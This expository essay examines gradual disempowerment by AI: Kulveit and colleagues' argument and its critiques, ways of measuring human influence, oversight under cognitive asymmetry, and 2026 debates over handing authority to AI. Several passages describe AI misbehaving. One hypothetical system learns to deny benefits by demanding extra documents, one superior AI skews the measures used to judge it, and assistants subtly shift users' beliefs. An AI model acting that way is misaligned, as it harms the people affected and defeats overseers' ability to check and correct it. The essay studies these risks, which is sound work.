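| Reaching agreement | Modest gains with private mediation, and none that Parisi and colleagues could detect with live facilitation |
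| Changing the rule and enforcing it | None |

In Ireland, shortening the five months of meetings to a single day would have cut the whole process from 25 months to about 20. It could then have contained problems that double as fast as every 14 months or so, instead of about every 17. Most of the delay came from parliament, the referendum and the drafting of the law. Those stages also gave the change its authority, and Tessler and colleagues say the Habermas Machine is not meant to produce binding policies on its own.

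The tools would save a larger share of the time if the mandate already existed. Suppose a law requires a platform to keep a standing panel of users and apply the removal threshold they choose. Wrongful removals start to rise, and nobody notices for 30 days. The panel takes another 30 days to meet and decide, and engineers change the threshold the next day, 61 days after the rise began. If online tools let the panel decide in two days, the total delay falls to 33 days, and the panel can contain faster-growing problems, those that double every 23 days rather than every 42. Thirty of those 33 days pass before anyone notices the rise, and shortening that period would require the platform to give the panel regular figures on wrongful removals.

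## 2025 to 2026: the argument that institutions will stop needing people

A panel of users can set a platform's removal threshold only if the platform has a reason to obey. Usually that reason is a law, which officials have to enforce, and the government that employs them needs taxes, workers and some cooperation from the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could end the government's need for people. In their scenario, institutions replace people one job at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost, until people can no longer influence those institutions. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

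### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting, buying and campaigning, and also without trying, because institutions need human labour and thought.
3. Replacing people with AI weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
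5. Trouble spreads between institutions. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and the new laws can make it wealthier.
6. If human influence weakens everywhere at once, people could lose it permanently, and in the extreme case even the means to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mostly on the second and third claims. A president who wanted to ignore a lost election would need soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and enough of them might refuse. A general strike could stop the trains and cut off the government's tax revenue. If AI did all this work, people could still vote, but few of them could make it hard for a president to ignore the result. Votes, strikes and refusals would weaken together because each relies partly on institutions needing people.

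One person's refusal has always been a weak check on an institution. Colleen Taylor objected to Robodebt from inside the department, and her superiors carried on with it. Refusal becomes powerful when enough people join in to stop the work. Automation could remove that possibility without taking away anyone's legal rights.

South Africa's relief grant can illustrate the fourth claim, since the government saves money whenever it wrongly refuses an applicant. If managers rewarded an AI system for cutting spending, it might learn to save more by asking every applicant for one more document than by catching fraud. Eligible people would then lose the grant without any official choosing that result.

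### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource and have less need to tax their people. Suppose a government has an income of $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the government loses

80 × ½ ÷ 12 ≈ $3.3 billion

If AI companies paid $90 billion of the total and wage earners only $10 billion, the same strike would cost about $0.4 billion. The government could hold out eight times as long for the same loss, and even longer if AI kept government offices running.

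Political scientists disagree about whether oil income makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally push them towards authoritarian rule. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of AI income would also depend on who controls it.

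Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one, which is encouraging for countries that already have working elections. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing people.

Qatar shows a different weakness in the argument, which is that being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Qatar's economy depends on human labour, but foreigners do most of the work, and they cannot vote and have little power to bargain. Its citizens receive generous public services but have little say in how the country is run. AI could leave people similarly comfortable but without influence if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income.

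Retired people are evidence against this argument. They do little paid work, yet many rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But these governments still depend on younger workers, who have reason to support this spending because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. There is no country where nobody's labour matters, so we can't observe what votes would achieve there.

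### The brake in Luhmann's theory

Luhmann, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes institutions that follow their own logic. In his theory, this is a permanent feature of modern society because each subsystem is operationally closed. Kulveit and colleagues add that the results have so far been tolerable for most people because companies that starved their workers or governments that ruined their taxpayers would have damaged themselves.

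Luhmann did not rely on institutions' need for people to restrain them. His example of the person without an identity card is about someone the economy can already do without. It supports the fifth claim, since being unneeded in one subsystem leads to exclusion from others. But Luhmann assumed that all communication requires conscious minds, which would mean institutions could never do without people entirely. If programs can carry on an institution's business among themselves, that assumption becomes a question of fact.

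No observation could refute closure, but the claim about dependence predicts that as institutions need people less, they will treat them worse or listen to them less. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies before and after they automate. However, ministers who want to cut benefits may also be the first to automate, which would make it hard to tell whether automation caused the change.

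### Conflict and backlash

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario includes only feedback that reinforces the loss of influence, and none that slows it. He attributes this to the systems approach itself, which is poor at describing conflict and people's capacity to act. On his reading, Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt only briefly, by assuming that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Luhmann's systems theory gave protest movements a larger role.

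Jedlička expects people to form opposing blocs, with those whose income depends on AI defending it and those who have lost work or independence organising against it. Countries would also diverge, because the EU, China and the United States have different laws and traditions. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point where reactions to AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology people fear exists, so warning about disempowerment might help prevent it.

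There are signs of such a reaction. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

But the writers won while the studios still needed them. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. The revolts suggest that people would probably resist losing their influence, but they don't show that resistance would succeed.

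Much depends on timing. Suppose people do all of an agency's work today and their share falls by a fifth each year. After three years they do 51% of it, and a strike would stop half the agency. After ten years they do 11%:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

A movement that takes ten years to organise would then have about a fifth of the leverage it had in the third year. The share of work is only a rough guide to leverage, because a few technicians who alone can restart the system might have more power than a thousand clerks. But the point about response delay applies here too, and people also lose the means of correcting the institution while they wait.

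Jedlička does not claim to predict the future. He allows that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they have before.

Kulveit had already answered a related objection in February 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. People who study the economy often say that the state will step in, while those who study the state say that culture will restrain it. Kulveit finds each reply reasonable alone but thinks they fail together, because the economy, the state and culture would all be relying less on people at the same time. This is a good answer to people who assume that another system will solve the problem, but it does not rule out a political movement that acts on all three at once, which is what Jedlička has in mind.

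Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the argument about culture. In the past, customs that left people unable to work could not spread far, because the societies that adopted them would have grown poor. That limit disappears once AI does the work.

### Attempts to measure human influence

Measurements could show whether people are losing influence and how quickly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in making law and policy, as well as its share of economic output, separately from the shares of labour and capital. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority.

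*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is shorthand and does not show how influence is distributed, so a score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some influence, or one where half the people have plenty and the rest have none. The paper also distinguishes a temporary loss of influence from a permanent one, in which people have no realistic way to recover it. The distinction matters for oversight because a government could safely hand over many decisions if it could take them back.

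The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to identify which of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one of their examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but has no time asks an AI to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates her view, she has taken part without being represented.

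The most common severe risk, serious distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of user who rates conversations may have changed. Users gave riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

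Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they connect the two studies. They expect people working with AI assistants to outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the assistants subtly change what those people value, important work may drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The conversations provide no test of this because they do not show whether an institution responds to anyone, and a claimant could understand her case perfectly and still be unable to change the decision.

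Skills would be easier to measure. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace staff with AI save money immediately but weaken abilities they still depend on, partly because fewer junior jobs produce fewer experts later. An agency could test this by switching off its software for one day each year and counting how many claims its staff decided correctly. If the number fell every year, the agency would be losing the people who could review the software's decisions or replace it.

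### Whether overseers must understand as much as the institution

People with leverage still have to know when to use it. Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have a roughly similar level of understanding, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, tell when power is arbitrary and judge an authority's record. He thinks they could do none of these things with a system whose reasoning they could not follow even with full access to it.

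Central banks seem to contradict this at first, because voters and legislators can check a bank's results even though few of them could set an interest rate. If a bank has an inflation target of 2% and inflation reaches 8%, anyone can see that it missed. To find out whether the bank could have avoided this, legislators can question its governor and consult economists who don't work for it. They can also choose a different governor next time. Rost accepts that this works, but says it works because the gap in expertise is limited.

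Someone who loses a court case may be unable to follow a 200-page judgment, but her lawyer and the judges who hear her appeal can. Rost points out that any sufficiently diligent reader could in principle follow it. In practice, most people depend on a few experts who have the skill to find a mistake and a reason to look for one.

These cases suggest that overseers don't need to understand the work as well as the people they oversee. Lay people can oversee experts if they can see the results and consult rival experts who don't answer to the institution. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A school may need software to build a timetable for 1,000 pupils, but any teacher can see whether it puts two classes in the same room at the same time.

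The weaker requirement can still fail. A separate statistics office usually measures inflation, and the check on a central bank would be worth much less if the bank compiled the figures itself. Rost expects a vastly superior AI to influence the measures by which people judge it, and to be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people value. Rival experts would then help only if some of them were AI systems too, and people would need a reason to trust those systems.

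Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the same ideas to six existing arrangements, from sentencing software in US courts to voluntary promises by AI companies. He rates each on six requirements, including accountability and people's power to contest decisions. The sentencing software predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do, yet he rates its legitimacy as strained because its maker keeps the method secret. He gives US regulation of medical devices that use AI his top rating for accountability, though the devices are somewhat more capable than the sentencing software. A well-designed check on a more capable system can therefore work better than a badly designed check on a simple one.

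Oversight was generally weaker where the AI was more capable, but Rost cannot tell whether capability caused this. The most advanced models also had the weakest rules, because companies had written those rules for themselves. Rost made all 36 ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses.

### How much governments have handed to AI agents

There appears to be no public count of the decisions that governments have delegated to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes potential uses of agents, such as collecting records from several departments to settle one application, but finds their reliability in public services a significant concern. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the evidence on agents in the public sector as emerging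 and context-specific. It draws on research in which civil servants reported that agents made oversight and coordination harder.

AI companies are more forthcoming about their own work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is different from deciding what to build, but a comparable figure from a benefits agency would be good evidence of how much the agency still depends on its staff.

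*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* expects managers to approve policies for whole classes of actions instead of approving individual actions. As the time to intervene shrinks, they would have to decide in advance what an agent may do and make sure that others can undo what it does. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that US agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the legal rules on giving reasons and on court review still assume that a human official did the work.

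*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every AI agent the government uses, along with the acts each may take. The proposal assumes that no accountable official can review agents' acts one by one, a premise the paper supports with more argument than measurement. But a public register would at least provide the missing count of agents, and would let people see which decisions an agency had handed over to AI before they had to appeal one.

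Members of the public are also starting to use agents. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini seek help in dealing with government. It collects figures for 12 services where officials or reputable sources have linked a surge in submissions to AI, though the figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Agents that navigate government websites on their own are not yet evident. According to the paper, the quickest remedy for a flood of requests is to suppress demand. That could shut out claimants who have only just become able to complain.

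### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November, AI companies began to argue publicly over this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that if the machine is demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver causes more deaths. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

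Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots or agents.

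Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a drug, but Axios stood by its report. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

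All of these executives say publicly that they want people to stay in control. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single drug or car journey, but not for an agency that decides 100,000 claims a day. Each decision is a task, but together, if they follow a standard that no legislature chose, they come close to governing. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of accumulation, in which nobody ever proposes handing over control. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Altman described something similar in July 2025, a society that relies on AI it cannot understand and drifts in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm.

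### The British proposal

Five days after the Axios report, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

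Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
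- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The guardrails cover several requirements of oversight, including the ability to find out what went wrong and change it. They are aimed mainly at the companies that build advanced models, and above all at the danger that AI will improve itself without human direction.

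Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every developer complied. A benefits agency's software might do exactly what the agency's managers want, pass an independent inspection and stop when they tell it to. If the managers want fewer claims, having humans in charge does not help the claimants. The first guardrail would protect claimants only if the people who can step in include claimants or someone accountable to them.
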